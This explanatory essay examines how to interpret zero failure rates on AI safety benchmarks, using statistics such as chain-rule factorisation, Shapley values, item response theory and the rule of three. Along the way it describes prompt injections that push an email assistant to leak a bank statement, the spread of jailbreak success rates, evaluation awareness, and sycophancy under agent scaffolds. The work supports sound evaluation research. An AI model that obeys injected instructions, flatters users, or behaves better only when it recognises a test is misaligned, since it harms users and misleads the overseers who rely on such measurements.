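# Attribution errors in safety benchmark results: crediting a zero to the model alone or to the test alone

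## What a zero on a safety benchmark means and how it is misread

A safety benchmark is a standard set of trials that measures how often an AI system does something harmful or forbidden. Every major AI laboratory now publishes benchmark results before releasing a model, and regulators have begun to rely on them, as Kaur notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). The result is usually a rate, such as the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A measured zero is a result with no recorded failure in any trial.

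People tend to take a zero on a safety benchmark either as proof that the model is robust or as proof that the test could not have caught a weak model. Either explanation may be partly right, but crediting the result wholly to one cause is an attribution error when another also contributed.

### How a benchmark produces a number

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an AI email assistant will obey strangers. The evaluator sets up a mock mailbox, gives the assistant tools for reading and sending mail, and asks it to summarise the day's messages. One message, apparently from a parcel company, contains a line telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that an AI system reads and meant to divert it from its user's task. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaPI* that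 web pages, documents and the output of software tools can also carry injections.

The assistant consists of a language model and its tools. The evaluator may also have installed a safeguard, which is a component outside the model, such as a classifier, that blocks inputs or actions. In this example, the safeguard blocks outgoing mail that contains account numbers. A scorer, which can be a rule, a classifier or a judge model, then determines whether a trial counts as a failure. Here the scorer is a simple rule that searches the log for a message sent to the outside address.

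The evaluator runs 200 such trials with different mailboxes and different injected lines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scorer counts as producing the harmful outcome, so 14 failures would give 7%, and none would give a measured zero. Tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce what it would normally refuse, work the same way, except that the scorer reads the model's answer. Tests for misalignment often have no attacker. The scenario presents a temptation, such as a chance to cheat unnoticed, and the scorer checks whether the model took it.

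The evaluator chose most of what happened in the mailbox. Test construction covers the choice of scenarios, attacks, number of attempts, tools, success criterion and scorer, and even how the results are calculated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published attack success rates count goals, and that some studies treat a goal as met if any of many attempts succeeds, while others allow only one attempt.

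Most readers want the number to measure only model robustness, which is the model's own tendency not to fail when it meets an attack or temptation that it could act on. The number does not isolate this tendency. According to Kaur, a harm rate also depends on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, and changing any of these changes the rate while the model stays the same. There is evidence that the effect is large. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks, reports more variation from the choice of scoring protocol than from the choice of prompts.

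### The failure rate as a product

Five things must happen before the scorer records a failure in the mailbox trial. The injected message has to reach the model. The model has to go along with it. It then has to manage the act, which means finding the right statement and issuing a valid command to send it. No safeguard may stop the message on its way out, and the scorer has to record what happened. Let r, g, c, n and s stand for the probabilities of these five steps, each taken given that all the earlier steps have occurred. Then

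P(recorded failure) = r × g × c × n × s

This is the chain rule of probability. It does not require the steps to be independent, because each factor is already conditional on the ones before it. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), on attacks that plant false entries in an assistant's stored memory, likewise multiplies the rate at which the entry gets in, the rate at which the assistant later retrieves it, and the rate at which the assistant then acts on it.

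Some safeguards filter inputs, for instance by deleting suspicious messages before the model reads them. These lower r, not n, so anyone assessing what the safeguards contributed has to examine both. The formula leaves out false alarms, which can only add to the count and so cannot explain a zero. Chouldechova and colleagues give a version that includes them, in which the expected recorded rate is the scorer's detection rate times the true failure rate, plus the scorer's false-alarm rate times the share of trials without a failure.

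Going along with an attack should be distinguished from completing it, because the two rates can differ greatly. In *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark for web-browsing agents, agents engaged with injected pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker's goal was complete at the end in only 17.1%.

If one factor in a product is near zero, the product is near zero too, and you can't judge the other factors from it. The table gives invented figures for three email assistants, all with the same recorded failure rate of 0.09%.

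| Assistant | Attack reaches model (r) | Model goes along (g) | Completes the act (c) | No safeguard stops it (n) | Scorer records it (s) | Recorded rate | Actual harm rate if every attack arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.2% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 0.09% | 2% |

Each assistant would get through 200 independent trials without a recorded failure about 84% of the time, and the three reports would look identical. The last column shows what happens when an attacker manages to deliver every injection. Assistant A's result hardly changes, while Assistant B sends out the bank statement half the time. Assistant C's low rate has several causes. Poor delivery and a model that mostly declined both lowered it considerably, and the model's clumsiness and the safeguard lowered it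 somewhat further.

Wang and colleagues report a net rate, which divides successful attacks by all attacks, and an effective rate, which first excludes attacks that they could confirm never reached their position in the material the agent reads. On one set of tasks, one of 48 attacks on the model Meta-SecAlign succeeded, a net rate of 2.1%. But 44 of the 48 had never reached their position, so the effective rate was one in four. Four attacks are far too few to estimate a rate, but they are enough to show that the net rate was low mostly because so few attacks were delivered. If no attack arrives, the net rate is a reassuring 0%, while the effective rate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

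### Crediting the model alone

The more familiar error is to read a zero as proof of a robust model. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a distinction that helps here, between descriptive and evaluative claims. "The scorer recorded no failure in these 200 trials" is descriptive, and nobody need dispute it. "The model is robust" is evaluative, and to get there from the first statement takes a number of further premises:

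1. The zero is not a matter of chance.
2. The attacks were strong enough to succeed against a vulnerable model.
3. The model was capable of the harmful act.
4. The scorer would have recognised a failure.
5. The model prevented the harm, and a safeguard did not.
6. The model behaved as it would outside a test.

The conclusion depends on all six. If they hold, it is reasonable, at least for attacks of the kind in the test. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure that all six hold.

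Readers easily forget that a zero can be due to chance, because it looks conclusive. Assistant C occasionally fails, but 200 trials will usually produce no failures.

Whether the attacks were strong enough depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picked. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published jailbreaks against a range of models with the same scorer, and success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% for six of the attacks to 94% for another. An evaluator who had picked only those six would have reported a zero and missed a serious vulnerability. An attack can also fail because the model never encounters it. Wang and colleagues say this partly explains a zero in their own results for a defence called CaMeL, where some runs never reached the injected text.

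A model should get credit for safety only if it could have done harm, because robustness concerns what a model does when it could do otherwise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) calls a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and for this reason recommends reading safety scores beside capability scores. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model *can* help with, say, a cyberattack. Incapacity is the good result there, but in a test of whether the model *will* do something, it is a rival explanation for a good result.

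The choice of scorer alone can produce a zero. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried one jailbreak on 150 combinations of request and model. A trained classifier recorded no successes, while a language model working from written criteria recorded 56, or 37.3%. The paper does not say which scorer was wrong, because disagreement alone cannot settle that and the two may define success differently. A reader who saw only the classifier's result would have no reason to suspect that another scorer might disagree.

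Many benchmarks test a whole system and report one figure for it. When a system with a guardrail refuses a request, either the guardrail or the model may have produced the refusal, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) points out that published results give only the combined effect. That may be all that matters to a customer who uses the complete system, but it is no use to someone who runs the same model without the guardrail or with a different one.

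The last premise is that behavior in the test predicts behavior in real use. This may fail because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a mock mailbox may behave better there than in a real one. The premise may also fail because the trials don't resemble real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) applies measurement theory to benchmarks and finds scores that rest on chains of proxies whose validity the designers assumed without justifying it.

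*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a similar list for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In these evaluations, a clean result assumes that the evaluators considered every relevant threat and drew out the model's full abilities, and that failure at the test task implies failure at the real one. The paper proposes that regulators require developers to state and defend such assumptions. Kaur gives three conditions for inferring safe behaviour in use from a test: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent real ones, and robustness beyond the prompts tried. Neither list separates the model from its safeguards, which is necessary to credit the model with the result.

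All of these lists rest on an idea that the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls severe testing. As *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) summarises it, a claim gains credibility when it passes a test that would very probably have exposed a flaw if there had been one. A zero supports the claim that a model is robust to the extent that a vulnerable model would have failed the test.

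### Crediting the test alone

Readers who know these pitfalls are prone to the opposite error. They find that the attacks were old, or that the scorer missed things, and conclude that the zero had nothing to do with the model. Their argument has two premises, and the second usually goes unspoken:

1. Something about the test was enough to produce a zero by itself.
2. Once one sufficient explanation of a result is in hand, no other cause was at work.

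The second premise is false. If a burglar fails to get into a house because the garden gate is locked, the gate fully explains why nothing is missing. But the front door may have been locked too, and the only way to find out is to try it. In the mailbox trial, the filter deleted the injected message, which is enough to explain the zero. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the model behind the filter would have ignored the message or obeyed it.

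A zero from a test that was practically incapable of finding failures is poor evidence that a model is robust. *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) quotes Mayo's principle that data agreeing with a claim are poor evidence for it when the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim. The claim may still be true, but people easily confuse "this test did not show that the model is robust" with "this test showed that the model is not robust."

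To update the odds that a system is high-risk after a clean result, Kaur multiplies them by the probability of that result from a high-risk system divided by its probability from an acceptable one. If every system would pass the test, both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. A reader who thought the model was as likely to be vulnerable as not should still think so after such a test. A reader who becomes more suspicious of the model is treating the result as evidence despite accepting that the test is uninformative.

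The first premise, that the test would have passed any model, is often overstated too. A weakness in a test doesn't show that every model would pass it. Suppose a vulnerable model would pass 60% of the time and a robust one almost always. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.6, so a reader who began at even odds should now put the chance that the model is vulnerable at about 37.5%. The zero is modest evidence of robustness and shouldn't be discarded. Kaur accepts the criticisms of safety benchmarks but denies that they make the benchmarks close to worthless. She compares the benchmarks to small medical trials, which once passed for evidence that a drug was safe if no adverse events occurred. After thalidomide and other failures, medical researchers kept running trials but learned to calculate how much each one could support.

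Sometimes several explanations of a result remain open. In the jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of eight systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. The systems may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the altered prompts, or the scorer may have failed to decode the answers. Maple and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which explanation is right, and more than one could be true of the same system. If the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

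## Dividing credit between two causes

Suppose a company hired a skilled red team last year to attack its email assistant with prompt injections, and the attacks succeeded in 40% of trials. This year the company has a new model but no red team, so its evaluators run 100 trials using a list of old injections from the internet and record no failures. The company announces that its failure rate has fallen from 40% to zero, and a reader wants to know how much of the fall to credit to the new model.

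Both the model and the attacks changed between the two tests, so there are four possible pairings of model and attacks. The table gives an invented true failure rate for each pairing, which is the share of trials that would fail if the test ran forever. The example has no safeguard and a scorer that makes no mistakes, so only the model and the attacks affect the rate.

| | Strong attacks | Weak attacks |
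|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 5% |
| New model | 4% | 0.5% |

The company tested the old model only with strong attacks and the new model only with weak ones. The new model could still fail sometimes, even though its measured failure rate was zero. If its true rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 independent trials would be 0.995^100, or about 61%. At that rate, the drop to explain is 39.5 percentage points, from 40% to 0.5%.

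### Why the order matters

The fall can be divided by making the changes one at a time, but the split depends on which change comes first. Replacing the model first lowers the rate from 40% to 4%, so the model accounts for 36 points. Weakening the attacks then lowers the rate to 0.5%, so the test accounts for 3.5 points. One could just as well weaken the attacks first, which lowers the rate from 40% to 5%. The test then accounts for 35 points and the model for the remaining 4.5.

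The new model's share of the fall is 91% if the two changes are counted in one order and 11% in the other, and both calculations are correct. Finding out which change the company made first would not help. If it replaced the model in March and lost its red team in June, those dates would not make the model any more responsible for the result.

The two orders give different results only because the factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The new model removes 36 points of failure under strong attacks but only 4.5 under weak ones, which seldom worked on the old model. The size of the interaction is the difference between these effects, 31.5 points. Comparing the effect of the attacks on the two models gives the same figure (35 minus 3.5).

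The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when two causes interact to produce a single result, there is no such thing as the amount that each contributed. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one lays the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, it would be absurd to measure who did more by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, and he thought people had confused the question of how much each cause contributed with the question of which of two rival causes produced a result. The second question makes sense, and evidence can sometimes settle it.

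### Failures that either change would have prevented

It helps to follow individual trials. Take 1,000 trials of the old model under strong attacks, of which 400 fail. Suppose that each trial has a definite outcome under every pairing and that neither change ever causes a new failure. The new model alone would prevent 360 of the 400 failures, and weaker attacks alone would prevent 350. Together they prevent 395. Since 360 and 350 add up to 710, at least 315 failures must be in both groups. In the simplest case, the new model alone could prevent 45 of the failures, weaker attacks alone could prevent 35, and either change would have been enough for the other 315. (If some failures stop only when both changes are present, the overlap is larger still.)

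The usual test of causation, the but-for test, works poorly for these 315 trials. It counts something as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. Suppose one of these trials runs this year, with the new model and a weak attack. With the old model, the trial would still not have failed, because the weak attack would not have worked on that model either. With a strong attack, it would still not have failed, because the new model would have resisted. The but-for test therefore finds that neither change prevented the failure, although the trial would have failed if neither change had been made. Philosophers call this overdetermination. A reader who credits the safety test alone has usually applied the but-for test to the model but not to the attacks.

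Epidemiologists can describe such cases in terms of sufficient and component causes. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. *Educational note*, a guide to types of causes, traces this approach to a 1976 paper by Kenneth Rothman. *Unraveling Causality*, a review of causal methods in epidemiology, explains that the approach addresses the question "why does it happen?", while counterfactual approaches such as the but-for test address "what if?".

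Each of the 315 failures required both a vulnerable model and a strong attack, so removing either would have prevented it. This year both are missing, and either absence alone would have been enough to produce the clean result.

Component causes also explain why shares of credit can add up to more than 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The total is 142% because many cases needed both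 causes and count towards each. Rothman and Greenland point out that such a sum has no upper limit.

By the same calculation, 90% of the email assistant's failures last year were attributable to the old model (36 of 40 points) and 87.5% to the strong attacks (35 of 40). Both figures are correct. The mistake is to subtract one of them from 100% and attribute the remainder to the other cause. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute in which people did this. In the 1970s, government scientists proposed in an unpublished paper that up to 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and replied that far less than 40% was left over. That reply assumes that each case has only one cause. A critic of the company's announcement would make the same error by showing that weaker attacks can explain 35 of the 39.5 points and concluding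 that the new model reduced failures by at most 4.5 points, because the new model reduces failures by 36 points against strong attacks.

### Averaging over the orders

If the shares must add up to the whole, the standard compromise is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group of players. It averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For the email assistant, the model gets (36 + 4.5) / 2 = 20.25 points and the test gets (35 + 3.5) / 2 = 19.25, which add up to 39.5.

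Per 1,000 trials, the Shapley value gives the model credit for all 45 failures that only it could prevent, plus half of the 315 overdetermined failures, which either change would have prevented, for a total of 202.5. The test gets credit for its own 35 plus the other half of the 315. This rule treats the two causes alike and is reasonable for splitting a bill. But the even split comes from the rule and would be the same whatever the evaluators had observed about the overdetermined failures.

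The 20.25 points are also easy to misread as a prediction. The company would have gained 36 points by replacing the model and keeping its red team, and it would lose 4.5 by going back to the old model under this year's weak attacks. No two pairings in the table differ by 20.25 points. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the new model needs to know how often it fails against the attacks it will meet, which the Shapley value does not measure.

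### Changing the scale

The two orders give the same split if we measure the changes as ratios instead of percentage points. The new model cuts the failure rate tenfold under strong attacks, from 40% to 4%, and tenfold under weak ones, from 5% to 0.5%. Weaker attacks cut it eightfold for either model. Together, the two changes cut it 80-fold. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. In base 10, the total fall is 1.90, of which the model contributes 1.00 and the test 0.90. The model's share is 53% in either order, and there is no interaction.

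I chose these numbers so that the effects multiply exactly, as they would if each change acted on a separate factor in a product of probabilities. Real rates rarely do this, and even when they do, that doesn't make the logarithm the correct scale. Someone counting stolen bank statements cares about percentage points, because 36 fewer thefts per hundred attacks is a much bigger gain than 4.5. Ratios may be more useful for estimating how many attempts an attacker needs, because a tenfold cut in the rate means ten times as many attempts on average, whatever the starting rate.

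The logarithmic scale doesn't work when the measured rate is zero. The true rate in the last cell is 0.5%, but the evaluators saw only 0 failures in 100 trials. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and as a rate approaches zero its logarithm falls without limit. Whichever change comes last therefore seems to deserve infinite credit, since it took the rate from 4% or 5% to zero. Analysts sometimes replace the zero with a small number, but then the answer depends on the number they choose. The new model appears to cut the rate under weak attacks tenfold if they count half a failure in 100 trials, and fiftyfold if they count a tenth of a failure.

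The company announced a zero rather than a rate of 0.5%, so credit can also be measured by how much each change raised the chance of getting a zero in 100 trials. That chance is nearly 0% for the old model under strong attacks, 1.7% if only the model changes, 0.6% if only the attacks change, and 61% if both do. On this scale, almost all the credit goes to whichever change comes last.

| What is being divided | Total change | Model's part if it changes first | Model's part if it changes last |
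|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 39.5 points | 36 points (91%) | 4.5 points (11%) |
| Logarithm of failure rate (base 10) | 1.90 | 1.00 (53%) | 1.00 (53%) |
| Chance of a zero in 100 trials | 60.6 points | 1.7 points (3%) | 60.0 points (99%) |

The last row also changes the answer to the but-for question. Most individual clean trials would have been clean with only one of the changes, but a clean run of 100 would have been very unlikely without both. The answer therefore depends on how many trials the evaluators choose to run. In a run of 10, the chance of a zero is 66% with only the new model and 60% with only the weaker attacks, so either change alone would usually have been enough.

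### Which comparison to make

Lewontin's main target was the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variation in a set of results among the factors that differ between them. He argued that its results, which can look like measurements of causes, are local, meaning that they depend on which cases happen to be in the sample and how common each one is. In the worked example, suppose a researcher pools results from both models in equal numbers, with half of the trials using strong attacks. The difference between models then accounts for 40% of the variance among the four pairings. With the same models and attacks, this share falls to 21% if only a tenth of the trials use strong attacks and rises to 83% if nine tenths do.

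The Shapley value is local in the same way. In a table with four cells, it equals the average effect of replacing the model when the trials are split evenly between the two sets of attacks, so it describes a benchmark with that mixture. If only a tenth of the trials used strong attacks, the new model's average effect would be 7.65 points instead of 20.25.

Rothman and Greenland describe chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have the right genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. A farmer who keeps only that strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, concludes that the trait comes from diet. Similarly, a laboratory that runs one attack set on many models will tend to attribute failures to the model, while a red team that tries many attacks on one model will tend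 to attribute them to the attack.

Demographers and economists meet the problem when they compare two groups. The Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, named after work published in 1955 and 1973, is best known for dividing the wage gap between men and women into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and a part due to differences in how employers reward them. (The name merges two methods which, according to *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, coincide only in special circumstances.) In the version that the sociologist Jann sets out, the gap R between groups A and B has three parts:

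R = E + C + I

E is the part due to different characteristics, valued at group B's rates of reward. C is the part due to different rates of reward, given group B's characteristics. I is the interaction between the two. In the email assistant example, A is last year's test, B is this year's, the attacks are the characteristics, and the models' failure rates are the rates of reward. E is then 3.5 points, C is 4.5 and I is 31.5, so most of the fall can't be credited to either cause alone.

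The decomposition can also start from the other group, as Giesecke and Jann show for men's and women's wages in *Decomposition methods*. Starting from last year's test, the attacks account for 35 points, the models for 36, and the interaction is minus 31.5, because the two parts overlap. To get only two parts, a researcher has to add the interaction to one of them. The choice of reference group determines which one, and therefore whether the weaker attacks explain 9% or 89% of the fall. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that this choice can reverse a study's conclusions.

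A share of credit therefore depends on the chosen scale, order and comparison, and has no definite meaning unless these are reported with it. The four failure rates are the same whichever choices are made. Lewontin made a similar point about genetics. He thought geneticists should study the "norm of reaction", a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The four-cell table is a small version of this, with models and attacks in place of genes and environments.

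Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's own examples for failing to distinguish effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to get from one to the other. The label "strong attacks" has the same problem. Even a complete table shows only the effect of swapping one set of attacks for another, not which property of the attacks made the difference.

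### A scaffold that helped one model and hurt another

In the worked example, each change is an improvement regardless of the other factor, and only the size of the improvement varies. Real interactions can be worse. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested leading models from early 2026 both directly and inside agent scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine its answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model break a question into sub-questions, answer each separately, and use those answers to decide on a final answer.

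One of the benchmarks measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each of its 500 multiple-choice questions, a user reveals opinions or a background that make one answer more welcome. The score is the percentage of questions on which the model resists this pressure.

| Model | Asked directly | With map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
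| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five pooled | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

The scaffold made Anthropic's Opus much more sycophantic and Meta's Llama much less so. These changes nearly cancel, so the scaffold appears to do nothing when the results are pooled. A test for interaction gave a p-value below 10^−32, so chance is not a plausible explanation for differences this large.

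No change of scale can remove this interaction, because any scale that keeps higher scores above lower ones will still show Opus falling and Llama rising. Taking logarithms worked for the email assistant because both models' rates moved in the same direction.

The Shapley value does badly here too. Suppose one report gives Opus's direct score and the next gives Llama's score with map-reduce, which is 19.2 points lower. The scaffold adds 18.8 points if the model changes first and takes away 16.8 if the scaffold changes first. Averaging the two gives the scaffold a gain of one point, which is far from its effect on either model.

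One possible explanation, which Gringras can't confirm, is that some of the sub-questions repeated details about the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus's did so for 50.4% of the questions and Llama's for 25.8%. Opus scored 46.0% when it left these details out, close to its direct score, and 18.7% when it included them. But Gringras sorted the questions by what the models had written, so the ones where the details were repeated may have been harder to begin with. Gringras also discloses a conflict of interest, since Opus was the main model used to build the test pipeline. Across the four benchmarks in the study, scaffolds still affected models differently when Gringras left Opus out.

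The study also contains a good example of what Lewontin warned about. Across all the benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Scaffolds still matter a great deal to someone about to run Opus inside map-reduce, even though it would be natural to conclude from the 0.5% figure that they hardly matter.

### Separating models from test items

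Researchers in educational testing face a similar problem, since a high mark may mean a good student or an easy exam. Their main tool is item response theory, which estimates a level for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question from the same set of answers. In its simplest form, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the probability that model m passes item j is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − b_j))

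where θ_m is the model's level and b_j is the item's difficulty. In a safety benchmark, a pass is a safe response. A model whose level equals an item's difficulty passes half the time. The formula implies that the log-odds of passing, the logarithm of the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, is simply θ_m − b_j. The gap between two models is then the same on every item, so on this scale there is no interaction.

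This separation works only if different models are tested on some of the same items, because a single model's score on a single test could come from any combination of level and difficulty with the right difference between them. The formula must also fit. In the worked example, the new model's advantage in natural log-odds is 2.77 under strong attacks and 2.35 under weak ones, so the formula nearly fits. The two-parameter version allows for this mismatch by multiplying θ_m − b_j by a number a_j, the item's discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates models on either side of its difficulty.

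*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study with the UK AI Security Institute, applied the method to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. Statistical tests rejected the one-parameter formula's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted discrimination values varied about tenfold within each one. The gap between two models on the log-odds scale therefore depends on the item, even though this scale seemed the most promising one for separating the model's contribution from the item's.

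The models' safety also varied along more than one dimension. One factor explained 47% of the variation in their safety levels across the benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they are confident only that there are at least two. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. Anyone who asks how much of a good score is due to the model therefore has to specify which of its tendencies they mean.

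The estimates also depend on which models are tested, and safety researchers usually have many items but few models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a similar study, had 11,435 items but only 29 models for one of its benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked the stability of their own estimates by splitting their models into two halves and fitting each separately. The 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding statistical assumptions that limit extreme values raised this to 68%.

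A model's level also includes influences other than robustness that affect its answers on all items. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on every item, the models' estimated levels rose by a median of 1.69 log-odds units.

A measured zero causes the same trouble here as it did with logarithms. If a model passes every item, its level θ has no finite best estimate, because a higher level always fits better. The probability of passing every item is the product of the chances of passing each one, and each chance rises with θ. With 100 items of difficulty 0, a model at level 3 would pass them all 0.8% of the time, a model at level 5 would do so 51% of the time, and a model at level 10 would do so 99.5% of the time.

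Similarly, the difficulty of an item that every model passes tends to minus infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items because they carry no information about differences between the models. Removing these and the unanswered items reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067.

They keep the models' levels finite by starting from a prior, an assumption made before seeing any answers about which levels are plausible. Their prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It gives the model that passed all 100 items a level of about 3.4, which corresponds to a failure rate of 3.4% on those items. With a standard deviation of 2, the level would be about 4.5 and the failure rate 1.1%. The threefold difference in failure rate comes entirely from the prior, because the model's record is the same.

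Harder items would do more to settle the question. In the one-parameter model, the information an item gives about a model's level is P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing. This is greatest when P is 50%. An item that the model passes 99.5% of the time, like the weak attacks on the company's new model, gives about a fiftieth of that maximum.

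## How much a count of zero rules out

The first premise behind "the model is robust" was that the zero is not due to chance. We can calculate how high the true failure rate could be while still producing no failures reasonably often. It makes sense to do this before crediting the model or the test, because a zero on a small test may need little explanation.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

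If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has the adverse event being studied.

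Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their endoscopic operations, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula gives 9.5%.

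A run of 100 trials with no failures leaves open any failure rate up to about 3%. Zhang and colleagues collected 100 responses in each condition of their guardrail study, so a zero in any one condition could rule out only rates above that. The limit is about 4.1% for 72 trials and 0.42% for 720. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

Published limits are sometimes higher than this formula gives. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defences against prompt injection, gives a 95% upper bound of 8.8% for a zero in 40 runs, whereas the formula gives 7.2%. An ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, but a rate can't be below zero, so after a count of zero only the 2.5% at the top remains. The interval therefore gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Replacing 0.05 with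 0.025 in the formula gives 8.8% for 40 runs, or roughly 3.7/n in general. *DefenseComposer* covers 26,222 runs in total, but the limit for a zero in a single 40-run condition has to be calculated from those 40.

Someone who treats the 3% upper limit after 100 clean trials as an estimate of the failure rate, and budgets for three stolen bank statements per hundred attacks, is probably budgeting for too many. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can cause this kind of error when people use them in later calculations. It recommends a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior. Several priors are meant to express ignorance, and they give different answers. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate after 100 clean trials is 0.98%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 0.50%.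 The paper therefore favours priors based on real information, such as how often similar systems have failed.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

Suppose the 720 trials are 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the model recognises a fake parcel notice as an attack on the first run, it will probably do so on the other nine, so those runs add little information. If repeats always agreed, the test would in effect have only 72 trials, and the limit would be 4.1% instead of 0.42%.

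Survey statisticians handle the cases in between with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same scenario are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different scenarios and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number of trials.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective trials | Upper limit on failure rate |
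|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 720 | 0.42% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 379 | 0.79% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 195 | 1.5% |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 113 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 72 | 4.1% |

The design effect describes the variance of an average, so for a count of zero it is only a rough guide.

Evaluators can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to take a value from a similar test that did record failures. Anthropic published results from one such test in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests. Attackers made ten attempts in each of 129 web-browsing scenarios. With safeguards off and the model reasoning before it answered, 3.70% of attempts (about 48) succeeded, all of them in 11 of the scenarios. The value of ρ was between about 0.36 and 0.83, depending on how evenly the successes were spread across those 11 scenarios.

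If ρ, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.6, ten runs of each of 72 scenarios are equivalent to 113 independent trials. A thousand runs of each would be equivalent to only 120, because the effective number of trials can never exceed the number of scenarios divided by ρ. Adding 72 new scenarios would increase the effective number far more.

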